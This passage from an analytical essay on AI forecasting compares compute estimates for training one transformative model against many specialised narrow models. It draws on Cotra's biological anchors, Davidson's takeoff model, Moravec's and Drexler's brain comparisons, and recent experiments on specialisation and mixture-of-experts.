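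Cotra also argues against very low compute requirements. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. If a transformative model needed only slightly more compute, some company would probably have trained one already, so Cotra ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27. Much the same argument applies to a set of small models. In 2020, a large company could have spent about $1 billion on a thousand training runs of AlphaStar's size, and nobody transformed the economy that way. The argument is weaker here, though, because a thousand specialised models also need a thousand sets of training data and people who can judge work in each field.

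### Forecasting without a "master run"

Cotra told Filan that specialised models might together be transformative sooner, but also that transformative AI might come later, because developers could afford the compute and still lack the data or training environments. Cotra thought considerations like these added considerable uncertainty, but less than the forecast already had. That isn't very reassuring, because the forecast's estimates of training compute span about 22 orders of magnitude.

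Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, says that AI almost certainly won't be developed the way the forecast assumes. He guesses that narrow systems will first prove useful for a few tasks, such as translation and search. Their success would attract money and attention, and their use would produce data for further training. The systems would gradually become less narrow, partly through better design rather than larger training runs. Eventually some combination of them, rather than one AI trained in a single "master run" to do the hardest work, would be able to automate enough of science and technology to be transformative.

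Karnofsky's scenario is a middle position in the debate about specialised systems. The systems start out narrow, but each might eventually do a broad range of work. Even so, no single training run would make AI transformative, and the forecast predicts when such a run becomes affordable.

Karnofsky still finds the forecast useful for setting limits. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford almost any training run that anyone has seriously suggested might be needed. They would also have had forty years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky therefore put the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, which answers a critique by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, similarly argues that most of the critique is about assumptions on AI development that Cotra's report explicitly doesn't make.

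This defence of the report is fair, but it limits what we can conclude from the report. If specialised models offer a cheaper route, an estimate of when the single-model route becomes affordable is still a reasonable guide to how late transformative AI might arrive, but it is little help in judging how early it might arrive.

### Many AIs, one training run

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) extended Cotra's method to AI that can do only part of the economy's work. Davidson estimates the number of years between AI that could readily take over a fifth of all cognitive work and AI that could take over all of it, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they prioritised it.

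This way of measuring progress suits a world of many models. Davidson's definition of AGI includes a group of narrow AIs working together, which Davidson thinks fits the forecasting model better than one general system does. The full *Takeoff speeds report* connects this to Drexler's AI services, where no single AI is as general as a person. Davidson does, however, expect a unified system very soon after AIs can collectively do everything.

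Yet the share of tasks AI can perform depends on the largest training run:

effective compute = quality of software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest run.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks when the largest training run reaches 10^32 FLOP, measured in terms of 2020 algorithms, and all of them at 10^36. Davidson's model doesn't add up separate training compute for each task, so if a contracts model and a protein model each needed 10^33 FLOP, a single run of that size would let AI do both kinds of work. That makes sense if one general model does both jobs, or if training the whole set takes about as much compute as training its most demanding member. It makes less sense if thousands of models are trained separately with similar amounts of compute.

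Total compute matters at the next step. Automating a task requires both AI that can perform it and enough compute to run that AI in place of everyone who does the task. In Davidson's simulations, a shortage of compute for running AI rarely holds automation back, although it can if AGI takes little compute to train.

The estimate for full automation also comes from the single-model forecast. The *Takeoff speeds report* starts from Cotra's median of about 10^35 FLOP for a transformative model and raises it to about 10^36 because AGI is probably harder. So Davidson allows AGI to consist of many narrow AIs but bases its compute requirement on one model about ten times the size of the human brain. If specialised models don't need to learn like a person, 10^36 FLOP could be much too high.

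The compute gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks is also uncertain. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, with one to eight plausible. If a horizon of ten seconds is enough for the first fifth of tasks and the rest require a month, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability among people, and between people and chimpanzees, suggest only about two. A smaller gap would leave less time in which AI could do much but not all of the economy's work.

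During that time, AI that can do part of the work of research speeds up the rest, which brings AGI forward. A simple calculation that ignores this effect gives eight years to cross the gap. The full model's best estimate is five, and its median across many simulations with varied inputs is three. Davidson also assumes that research on chips and software is somewhat easier to automate than the general economy, so AI might be doing 40% of that research by the time it can do 20% of everything else. A specialised chip-design model could therefore bring AGI forward even if it did nothing else. From the same estimates of what training requires, Davidson's model gives a median date for AGI of 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's, partly because it includes this speed-up and partly because it allows for more spending.

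### How the 2020 inputs have fared

Both dates now look late, mainly because algorithms improved faster than expected, which has little to do with the number of models. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, but they ignored the trend towards longer training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year, a gain of about 200%. The physical compute used in the largest runs grew about 3.6 times a year, the same growth Cotra had expected for physical compute and algorithms combined. With the threefold gain in efficiency included, effective compute grew about 10.7 times a year.

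The mistake came largely from relying on one narrow task. Cotra's main source measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and found that this halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a well-defined test, and partly because a general model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Efficiency at the frontier actually improved faster than it had on the AlexNet test. Later research suggests that AlexNet was an easy task with few big gains left to find. This is some evidence against expecting general models to fall behind because they have too many things to learn.

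In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's model, and the estimated date of AGI moved to 2030. The correction changed the growth rate but not the target, so it doesn't test whether one model's training compute was the right target.

Evidence about horizons is harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take a person. When the blog post appeared, the best models were approaching tasks that take a full day, and the post concludes that a horizon of seconds was too short. But Cotra's horizon is how long a model has to work during training before it gets useful feedback. A model trained mostly to predict the next word might complete a day's work because skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, a possibility Cotra lists. Developers now also train models by rewarding them for completing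 whole tasks, so it is hard to tell how much each kind of training contributed.

The post also argues that AI probably doesn't need a horizon of years, since most long projects can be divided into shorter ones. Companies finish long projects even when employees leave within a year and others take over. This is an argument for dividing work over time, much like Drexler's argument for dividing it among services. Ngo's worry about what gets lost in a handover applies to both.

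Today's models are still well short of Cotra's targets. Kaplan puts most of the 2026 Claude models at less than 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency has tripled every year, that is equivalent to less than about 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is under a hundredth of even Cotra's short-horizon median. These models haven't made the economy grow ten times faster, so they don't contradict Cotra's estimates, but they do a lot of useful work with far less compute.

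Faster growth also makes the choice of horizon less important. The post argues that the differences between horizons hardly matter when the whole forecast covers twelve orders of magnitude, which seems a little too strong. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, crossing the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long medians would take almost seven years. That is about half as long as Cotra's inputs implied, but still a large difference when the corrected forecast is only a few years away.

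## Can a brain comparison be applied one task at a time?

Cotra sized a transformative model by comparing it with a whole human brain. A specialised model does only part of what a person does, so a forecaster might compare it with part of a brain instead. If translating text uses 1% of the brain, for example, a translation model might need about 1% of the computing power. Researchers were building estimates from parts of the brain decades before Cotra's report, though they mostly wanted to know how fast a computer would have to be to run human-level AI, not how much computation it would take to train it.

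### Moravec's retina estimate

In the early 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec was working on computer vision with machines that ran about a million instructions per second. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls first counting the brain's switching operations, roughly a trillion a second. By the mid-1980s he had a better method, which was to take a part of the nervous system whose function was known and ask how much computing the same job would take.

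He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the calculation. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain, and each one signals an edge or a movement in a small patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Matching it therefore takes

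1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 million. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain comes to about 10^14 instructions per second.

The last multiplication is the shakiest step. Moravec first scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13, but switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are too different to compare by volume, because the retina is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. Moravec replied that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same materials and energy, so volume should be the better guide.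 He accepted that the retina is untypical and that his figure could be too high or too low.

The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates motion, adapts to different light levels and signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear. Cotra's forecast draws on Joseph Carlsmith's investigation of the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimates that neural networks built to predict the retina's output would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second. But the networks reproduce the exact firing of nerve cells, which may be far more than vision requires, and Carlsmith treats the estimates as weak evidence.

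Moravec also checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, one-thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, but one-third and one-thousandth are also plausible.

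### Drexler's comparison of narrow tasks

Chapter 40 of Drexler's 2019 report, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, applies this kind of check to several tasks. Drexler picks a narrow task that AI does about as well as people and works out what share of a 10^15 FLOP-per-second machine the AI needs to do it at human speed. Such a machine cost about $150,000 in 2017. He then estimates what share of the brain's activity an equivalent task takes up. Dividing the brain's share by the machine's share gives the machine's capacity as a multiple of the brain's.

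For speech, Drexler uses Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which transcribes English and Mandarin about as accurately as people do. It needs about 10^9 FLOP per second for each speaker, a millionth of the machine's capacity. He estimates that the relevant areas for hearing and language make up more than 1% of the brain, and supposes that transcription would take a tenth of that, or a thousandth of the brain. A thousandth divided by a millionth is 1,000, so the machine would have the capacity of 1,000 brains.

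| Task | Running cost (FLOP per second) | Share of machine | Assumed share of brain | Machine's capacity in brains | Implied figure for one brain (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting images into 1,000 classes, ten a second | 10^10 | 10^-5 | 10^-3 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 10^-6 | 10^-3 | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10^11 | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 100 | 10^13 |
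| Moravec's retina comparison | – | – | – | 10 | 10^14 |

Drexler concludes from this range of 10 to 1,000 that the machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw computing capacity. The brain shares don't need to be accurate, as long as they aren't far too high. The result for speech would reverse only if transcription took less than a millionth of the brain, which is about 100,000 neurons, or roughly as many as an insect has. This is a good argument about speech, but weaker evidence about the rest of the brain.

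### A training estimate for one task

These figures are for running a trained system. Moravec expected developers to train robots' software on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, and then copy it into every robot. A forecaster can estimate the compute needed for training by applying Cotra's formula to a narrow task.

Suppose a task needs a model 1% of the size of Cotra's brain-sized one. It would run at 10^14 FLOP per subjective second and have 3 × 10^12 parameters. With the same 32-second horizon and the same rule for data,

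examples = 1,700 × (3 × 10^12)^0.8 ≈ 1.6 × 10^13

training compute = 10^14 × 32 × 1.6 × 10^13 ≈ 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

The full-sized model needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP on the same assumptions. The narrow model is a hundredth of the size but needs about one four-thousandth of the compute, because it also needs fewer examples. Both figures are illustrative and are not Cotra's medians.

Real narrow models have needed far less than 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Drexler gives translation 1% of the brain but puts the translation system's training at about 10^21 FLOP, so the estimate is about fifty million times too high. For image recognition, at a thousandth of the brain, the formula gives about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Drexler's figure for the actual training is about 10^19, which makes that estimate about eighty million times too high.

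Most of the error for translation comes from the brain comparison rather than the formula. The real system ran at 10^11 FLOP per second, while the brain comparison implied 10^14. If we start from the measured speed, keep Cotra's ratio of speed to parameters, and use a horizon of one second because a reader can judge each sentence separately, the formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, only six times the actual figure. This suggests that measured speed is a much better starting point than a share of the brain, though one match isn't strong evidence, especially since a 32-second horizon would have made the estimate 200 times too high.

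The thousandfold difference in speed has two sources. Cotra assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, a hundred times what Drexler's translation example implies, and then gives the model ten times that speed. The hundredfold difference may arise because the brain needs less computing than Cotra assumed, because translation uses much less than 1% of the brain, or because the translation system did much less than a human translator does. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the compute used to run one system.

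Cotra also used animal brains to estimate the compute needed to train a model for one narrow task, learning an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. Cotra guessed that this would take a model larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with about 3 billion parameters and a speed of 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Since a person needs hours to learn a game well, Cotra set the horizon at one hour. Training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million, which Cotra thought explained why nobody had done it.

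That model is the same size as the one in the second translation calculation, but it needs 3,600 times as much training compute, solely because its horizon is longer. Even if we could measure perfectly how much of the brain a task uses, we would still not know the horizon's effect on training compute.

### How much of the brain does a task use?

Carlsmith gives estimates like Moravec's and Drexler's less weight than estimates based on how neurons and synapses work, which suggest that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith's full report shows why by attempting a comparison for image recognition. An efficient network with about human accuracy at sorting images needs 10^10 FLOP per second to handle ten images a second. Carlsmith then has to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much larger the network would have to be to fully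 match human vision.

The second number matters because people recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object and cope better with unfamiliar images. Carlsmith tries factors of 10, 100 and 1,000, and admits that the last is more or less made up. With shares of the brain between 1% and 0.003%, the results for the whole brain run from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, a range of more than four orders of magnitude from a single task. The choice of task matters too, since a leading network that also locates the objects in an image needs about 300 times as much arithmetic per image.

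Better measurements might not solve the problem, because the share may not be well defined. Carlsmith asks what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that this question has an answer, even one as loose as "at least a millionth". Drexler's confidence that his shares can't be wildly wrong depends on a true share existing.

The comparison also gives absurd results for some tasks. A computer can multiply two long numbers in one FLOP, but a person needs a lot of effort. If the multiplication occupied 1% of someone's brain for a minute, the same method would put the whole brain at less than two FLOP per second. Carlsmith answers that evolution didn't shape the brain for arithmetic, so recognising predators and food is a fairer test. This is reasonable for vision and perhaps for speech, but less reassuring for bookkeeping or contract law, which the brain didn't evolve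 to do either.

Many neuroscientists doubt that particular tasks belong to particular parts of the brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister says that brain regions are so interconnected that a signal put into one turns up in many others. He makes an exception for the retina, whose function is fairly clear. An experiment described in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025) supports this view. Mice had to indicate whether a pattern had appeared on the left or the right. The pattern was more likely to appear on one side for a while, and then the odds switched. The mice learned to use these odds, and the researchers found traces of the resulting expectation in at least 20% to 30% of brain regions, from early visual areas to those that control movement.

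A brain region can show signs of a task without mostly working on it, and Drexler measures a task's share of the brain's activity rather than of its anatomy. If the true shares are larger than he assumes, his conclusion about hardware gets stronger, because the compute needed to run each task then implies a smaller total for the brain. A forecaster who starts from a fixed figure for the brain and multiplies it by the share would instead conclude that each narrow model needs more compute.

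### What a list of tasks leaves out

Drexler could include only tasks that AI already did well, because he needed working systems whose computing use could be measured. Those are probably the tasks that need the least computing. Hanson made a similar complaint about Moravec in 1998. He said that the fields where progress had followed faster hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, were ones that many AI researchers had avoided because they expected computing power to be the obstacle. Those researchers chose problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

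Language models have made many more tasks available for comparison, but they don't fit the method well. The same general model translates, writes code and summarises contracts, so the compute needed to run it doesn't measure the compute needed for any one of these skills.

The three tasks that Drexler measures account for about 1.2% of the brain, based on his figures. He assumes that the rest needs a similar amount of computing for its size. Some of it must decide which task to do next, connect what a person hears with what they see, and keep a plan in mind for weeks. A set of narrow models would also need something to do this work, and the table doesn't include the computing required.

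Drexler's measure of brain activity also deliberately excludes the formation of long-term memories, whereas Carlsmith counts learning a new task as one of the things a brain-like system has to do. Drexler argues that training costs matter little in practice because developers can spread them over any number of copies. That is a good argument about the price of each translation, but a compute-anchored forecast estimates when somebody can afford to train the first copy.

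Drexler's service-building services could train a model for a task that no existing service covers, but the first user would have to wait for it and pay for the data and computing. In an economy that keeps producing new kinds of work, someone would always be waiting and paying for a new model.

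## Is it cheaper to train many narrow models than one broad one?

An economy that runs on narrow models needs many of them, but each can be small. The main economic argument for having many is that smaller models are much cheaper to train. The savings depend on how much knowledge the models have in common.

### Why cost grows with the square of size

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly

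training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. A developer could train a huge model on very little text, but most of the parameters would go to waste. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model in 2022, recommended increasing both together, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model ten times as large then needs ten times as much text and a hundred times as much compute.

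Drexler applies this rule in *Orchestrating Intelligence* to a model with 500 billion parameters. The same budget would train 100 models of 50 billion parameters, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the figures are:

| Models | Tokens for each | Compute for each | Total compute | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 500 billion | 10 trillion | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.5 trillion |
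| 100 of 50 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 trillion |
| 10,000 of 5 billion | 100 billion | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 50 trillion |

Together, the small models can hold 10 to 100 times as much information as the large one. Drexler adds that they produce 10 to 100 times as much output per dollar once they are running.

The square is an approximation. In Cotra's formula, data grows more slowly than model size, so a model ten times as large takes 63 times as much compute to train, rather than 100. Companies also train small models on far more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla rule, because a well-trained small model is cheap to run. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* that developers train many of the best models, even those with fewer than 7 billion parameters, on 4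 to 30 trillion tokens. If each 5-billion-parameter model in Drexler's example read the same 10 trillion tokens as the large one, the budget would be enough for 100 of them rather than 10,000.

A bigger problem is that the example shows only what can be trained on the budget, not that the small models could do the large one's work.

### The cost of a shared core

Suppose a general model has size 1 and costs 1 to train. N specialists divide its specialised knowledge equally, but each also needs the shared core, which is a fraction s of the whole. Each specialist then has size s + (1−s)/N. If developers train all of them separately, the total is

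cost = N × (s + (1−s)/N)².

This formula is an illustration, not a published result. With 100 specialists and no shared core, training all of them costs a hundredth as much as training the general model. If the core is 10% of the whole, the total is about 1.2 times the cost of the general model, because every specialist has to learn the core and so costs a little over a hundredth as much as the general model.

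Training 100 specialists costs the same as training one general model when the core is about 9%. For N specialists, the break-even core is 1/(1 + √N), which is 20% for 16 specialists and only 1% for 10,000. Dividing the work among more specialists therefore eventually raises the total cost. With a 10% core, the total is lowest with nine specialists, which together cost about a third as much as the general model.

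The obvious remedy is to train the core once, copy it, and train each copy further in its own field. Suppose the training data divides in the same proportions as the knowledge. Developers then use each piece of data once, just as they would for the general model, but they use it to train a smaller model. The total cost falls to s + (1−s)/N. For 100 specialists, the two approaches compare as follows:

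| Shared core | Cost if trained separately | Cost if the core is trained once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 9.4 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 26 | 0.51 |

Some of the assumptions behind these figures favour specialists too much. One is that a general model has to be as large as all its fields put together. Another is that learning one field doesn't help with the others beyond the core they share. A third is that a model can learn the core first and the speciality afterwards without losing anything.

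### Does a general model have to grow with every field?

Languages are a convenient test, because researchers can add them to a model one at a time. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using more than 400 languages. It estimates how much bigger a model and its training data must be to cover more languages without getting worse at any of them.

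A single model needs about 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text to cover four times as many languages, which takes about 3.8 times as much compute. Training a separate model for each language would take four times as much compute, so the single model takes slightly less. If its parameters and text both had to grow in proportion to the number of languages, it would take 16 times as much.

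The general model does this well because learning one language helps it learn others. It needs about 32% less text in each language after the expansion than before. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese benefit from being learned together, but Urdu and Pashto did badly in combination with every other language considered. Languages also describe the same world, so they probably have more in common than contract law and chemistry do.

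In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer by estimating how much data pre-training was worth for text and code. Longpre and colleagues studied a similar question for languages, comparing 2-billion-parameter models trained on one language from scratch with models that started from a multilingual base. The models that started from the base did better at first, but the ones trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the base, which is fair if somebody has already released one. The head start lasts longer for larger models, and Longpre and colleagues estimate that at ten times the size, a model trained from scratch would need about 4.5 times as many tokens to catch up.

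Sometimes a narrow model can't learn its task at all without broader training. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows this with an artificial task. A network sees a string of ones and zeros and has to say whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones. There are four simple versions, each with its own four positions to check, and a hard version that combines all sixteen.

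Of 40 networks trained on the simple and hard versions together, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard version alone learned it, although they saw five times as many hard examples. The likely explanation is that networks trained on both first learn the four simple answers and then combine them, which is much easier than finding the right sixteen positions at once.

Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. The networks that succeeded also needed to learn only the four parts of the task. This supports training a medical model on basic biology, but not necessarily on Roman history.

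### When to split

Seto and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, tested the remedy. They sorted a large collection of web text into 16 groups by topic and trained one model on all of it for a while. They then made 16 copies of the model and trained each on a different group. They wanted to know how much of a fixed training budget to use before making the copies.

Without a shared stage, specialists with 1.3 billion parameters did much worse than a single model trained on everything. With a shared stage of about 40 billion tokens they roughly matched it, and with a longer one they did better. For a total of 720 billion tokens, the best split was 340 billion shared, which left about 24 billion for each of the 16 specialists. Each specialist therefore got 93% of its training from the shared stage. Giving all 16 the same amount of training separately would have taken about eight times as many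 tokens.

Very small models, with 125 million parameters, were an exception. They did best with no shared stage, because even one specialist's portion of the budget was plenty of text for a model that size. When the shared stage was short, four specialists did better than 16 or 64, and 16 caught up only when it was longer. This fits the shared-core calculation, in which a large set of specialists wastes the most compute relearning the same things.

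Some shared training can help even without shared facts. In a smaller experiment, Seto and colleagues had models memorise two random phone books of 80,000 entries each. When training was short, the models did best if they spent 20% to 40% of it on both books together, even if no entry appeared in both. Presumably the shared training taught them the format of a phone book.

The gain from splitting was modest. The specialists scored 1.5% to 2% higher on general question-answering tests than single models of the same size. Sixteen specialists with 2.7 billion parameters each also scored 0.6% higher than one model with 6.7 billion, so the two approaches reached about the same quality with the same total training compute. The specialists' advantage is that only one has to run at a time, and it is less than half the size of the general model.

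Seto and colleagues also estimate that, at large budgets, a single model would need up to 50 times as much data to match the specialists. The estimate compares models of the same size, which makes the figure less impressive. More data does little for a small model that has reached its capacity, so a developer with a large budget would train a bigger one.

All these experiments are small. The 720-billion-token budget is about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of 10^26. As the budget grew, the best proportion of tokens for the shared first stage fell, although the number of tokens in that stage rose. Specialisation might therefore account for most of the compute in a much larger project.

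### How long does specialising take?

A company that starts from a finished model may need very little further training. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, to German medicine. The models typically reached 90% of their total gain on medical exam questions after 3.5 billion tokens of further training. Developers commonly train a base model on 4 trillion tokens or more, which is more than a thousand times as many.

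But the models stopped improving early partly because they had little more to gain from this training. Doll and colleagues also tested them on health conversations, using marking schemes written by doctors, and only two of the eight scored better than before the training. A small specialising stage takes little compute, but it may not make a model much better in its specialty.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues got more encouraging results in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025). They took models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained them further, on general web text or on text about law, medicine and accounting. As the models got larger, the specialised ones did better on professional exams than the general ones while using less training compute. They also forgot less of what they had already learned.

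The length of this stage determines whether the base model still accounts for most of the compute. It would take more than a thousand specialists trained at the rate for German medicine to use as much compute as one base model of the same size, but only 14 at the rate in the Apple experiment.

Introducing specialist data only at the end of training may also be a mistake. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, tested this with small collections of chemistry texts, music notation and mathematical proofs, each about 300 million tokens. It compared models that saw this material only in a final stage with models that also saw it throughout pre-training, as up to 5% of the mixture. Early exposure reduced the pre-training needed to reach a given result by a factor of 1.4 for chemistry, 1.56 for proofs and 1.75 for music.

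Early exposure to a field's data also partly made up for a model's smaller size. On proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it. On chemistry, early exposure closed only 23% of the gap between ordinary models of those sizes, probably because the general text already contained much chemistry. Specialising a shared base model afterwards therefore works best for fields that resemble its training data. For unusual fields, it's better to build the speciality into the base, but that makes the base less useful for other fields.

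A company would have to pay for that base itself. DatologyAI estimates that training a 1-billion-parameter model this way costs more than fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter one, and that the lower running costs make up the difference only after about a trillion tokens of use. That might suit a large law publisher, but probably not a single hospital.

### Specialists inside one model

The training formula should count only the parameters that a model uses for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model these are a small part of the total, because the router sends each token to only a few of the model's many small networks, called experts. A general model can therefore store a lot of specialised knowledge without using compute on all of it for every token.

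Using only a few of a model's experts at a time saves a lot of compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts that, with a budget of 10^22 FLOP, a model with about 3% of its experts active at a time would be more than seven times as efficient as an ordinary one. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that models with a smaller active share made better predictions at each of the five budgets it considers. The best models had more parameters in total but used fewer of them at a time.

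Drexler says in a note that using a mixture of experts reduces computation by a constant factor without changing how computation grows with model size. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) mostly supports this. But according to *Towards Greater Leverage*, the advantage grows with the compute budget. In that case a large general model would benefit more than a small specialist, which would undo some of the saving in Drexler's example.

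Attempts to estimate the size of the shared core by checking which experts these models use for which subjects have so far given conflicting results. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined three models with 64 or 128 experts in each layer. In the layers they describe in detail, between two and five experts received 30% to 70% of the router's weight across all subjects, from mathematics to law. Disabling this group in a single layer of one model reduced the share of correct answers from 39% to 12% or less.

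That looks like a shared core, but by default they recorded the router's choices at the last token of each question, which may look much the same in every subject. They also didn't systematically test whether disabling other experts would do as much damage. *PreMoE* (2025) reports a different pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a larger model with 256 experts per layer. Different fields shared 80% to 86% of their 128 most important experts, but only 4% to 16% of their top two.

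Removing experts is a more direct test. In *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) used 25 examples from a field to decide which of DeepSeek-R1's experts to keep for it. With half the experts, the average score across eight tests was 66.6, compared with 67.2 for the full model. With a quarter of them, it was 45.2. Mathematics scores held up well even then, but the score on a medical licensing exam fell from 93 to 27.

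Training also affects how much of a model is needed for one field. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a model with 128 experts per layer and made all the words in each document share a limited pool of experts. Experts for related subjects ended up grouped together, without anyone labelling the subjects. Using a quarter of its experts for one field, the model lost about one percentage point, and using an eighth, it lost about three. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model lost about 10 and 15 points respectively. With all its experts, the EMO model did about as well as the ordinary one, though slightly worse on some tests.

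These shares allow only a rough calculation, because removing experts mainly saves memory and hardly changes the amount of arithmetic for each word. Under the square rule, a separate model half the size of the general one takes a quarter as much compute to train, so training four of them would take as much compute as training the general one. If an eighth of the size is enough, the number rises to 64.

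EMO also suggests that specialists can be cut out of one general model. A model made from a quarter of EMO's experts did as well as or better than one of the same size trained from scratch. Michaud and colleagues found that removing parts of an ordinary language model and briefly retraining the rest was a more efficient way to get a small model for Python code than training a new one. After enough retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, seemingly because the knowledge of Python was spread throughout the model. Both methods require training the general model first, which is the most expensive step.

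### Data, people and upkeep

Drexler says he based his figure of 10,000 models on "only computational costs". The other costs grow with the number of models, however small each one is.

Data may run out before compute does. By the Chinchilla rule, a 5-billion-parameter model needs 100 billion tokens. The German medical collection that Doll and colleagues used has only 9.5 billion, even though medicine is a large field and German is widely spoken. Developers can repeat scarce data, but only a limited number of times. In DatologyAI's experiments, models trained only on specialised text began to get worse on new examples after about five passes. When the same text was a small part of a general mixture, models could train on it for dozens of passes before this happened. General data is therefore useful even to a developer who doesn't care about general knowledge, because it allows more passes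 over a small specialised collection.

Human labour is probably the largest expense for very small models. At the price Cotra gives for AlphaStar, about $1 million for 10^23 FLOP, training one 5-billion-parameter model would cost $30,000 and training 10,000 would cost $300 million. Suppose each model also took a year of a specialist's time, at $150,000, to choose the data and check the results. The specialists would cost $1.5 billion, five times as much as the computing. The salary and the year are guesses, and Drexler expects AI to do more of this work. But even much less human time would cancel most of the saving from making the models so small.

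Checking a specialist model properly also takes some expertise. When Doll and colleagues had another AI model compare answers, the German medical models seemed nearly fully trained after 1.7 billion tokens, about half the training they needed to approach their best exam scores. Much of the early improvement was in style, so the models sounded like doctors before they knew much more medicine, and a buyer without medical training might not notice.

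Separate specialist models have a clear advantage in upkeep. Developers who add new data to a finished general model risk making it worse at something else, so the safest approach is to repeat the later stages of training for every field. If ten fields each need one update, and every update means retraining for all ten, the general model needs 100 rounds of training, while separate specialists need ten.

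Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tested a way to avoid this. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model and trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. They then combined these into one mixture-of-experts model and trained only its router, using 5% of the fine-tuning data. To update the code expert, a developer retrains only that expert and the router.

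The combined model scored 49.1 on average across seven kinds of test, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on everything together. It matched the retrained model in mathematics but scored ten points lower in code. Its conversational ability was also ten points below the original model's, although full retraining caused a smaller drop of the same kind. These are small losses in exchange for being able to update one field at a time, at least with four experts.

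The saving lasts only as long as the base model stays in use. When a better base comes out, the old experts won't work with it, so their owners have to retrain all of them or keep using the old base.

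## How much compute have specialised models used, and what have they achieved?
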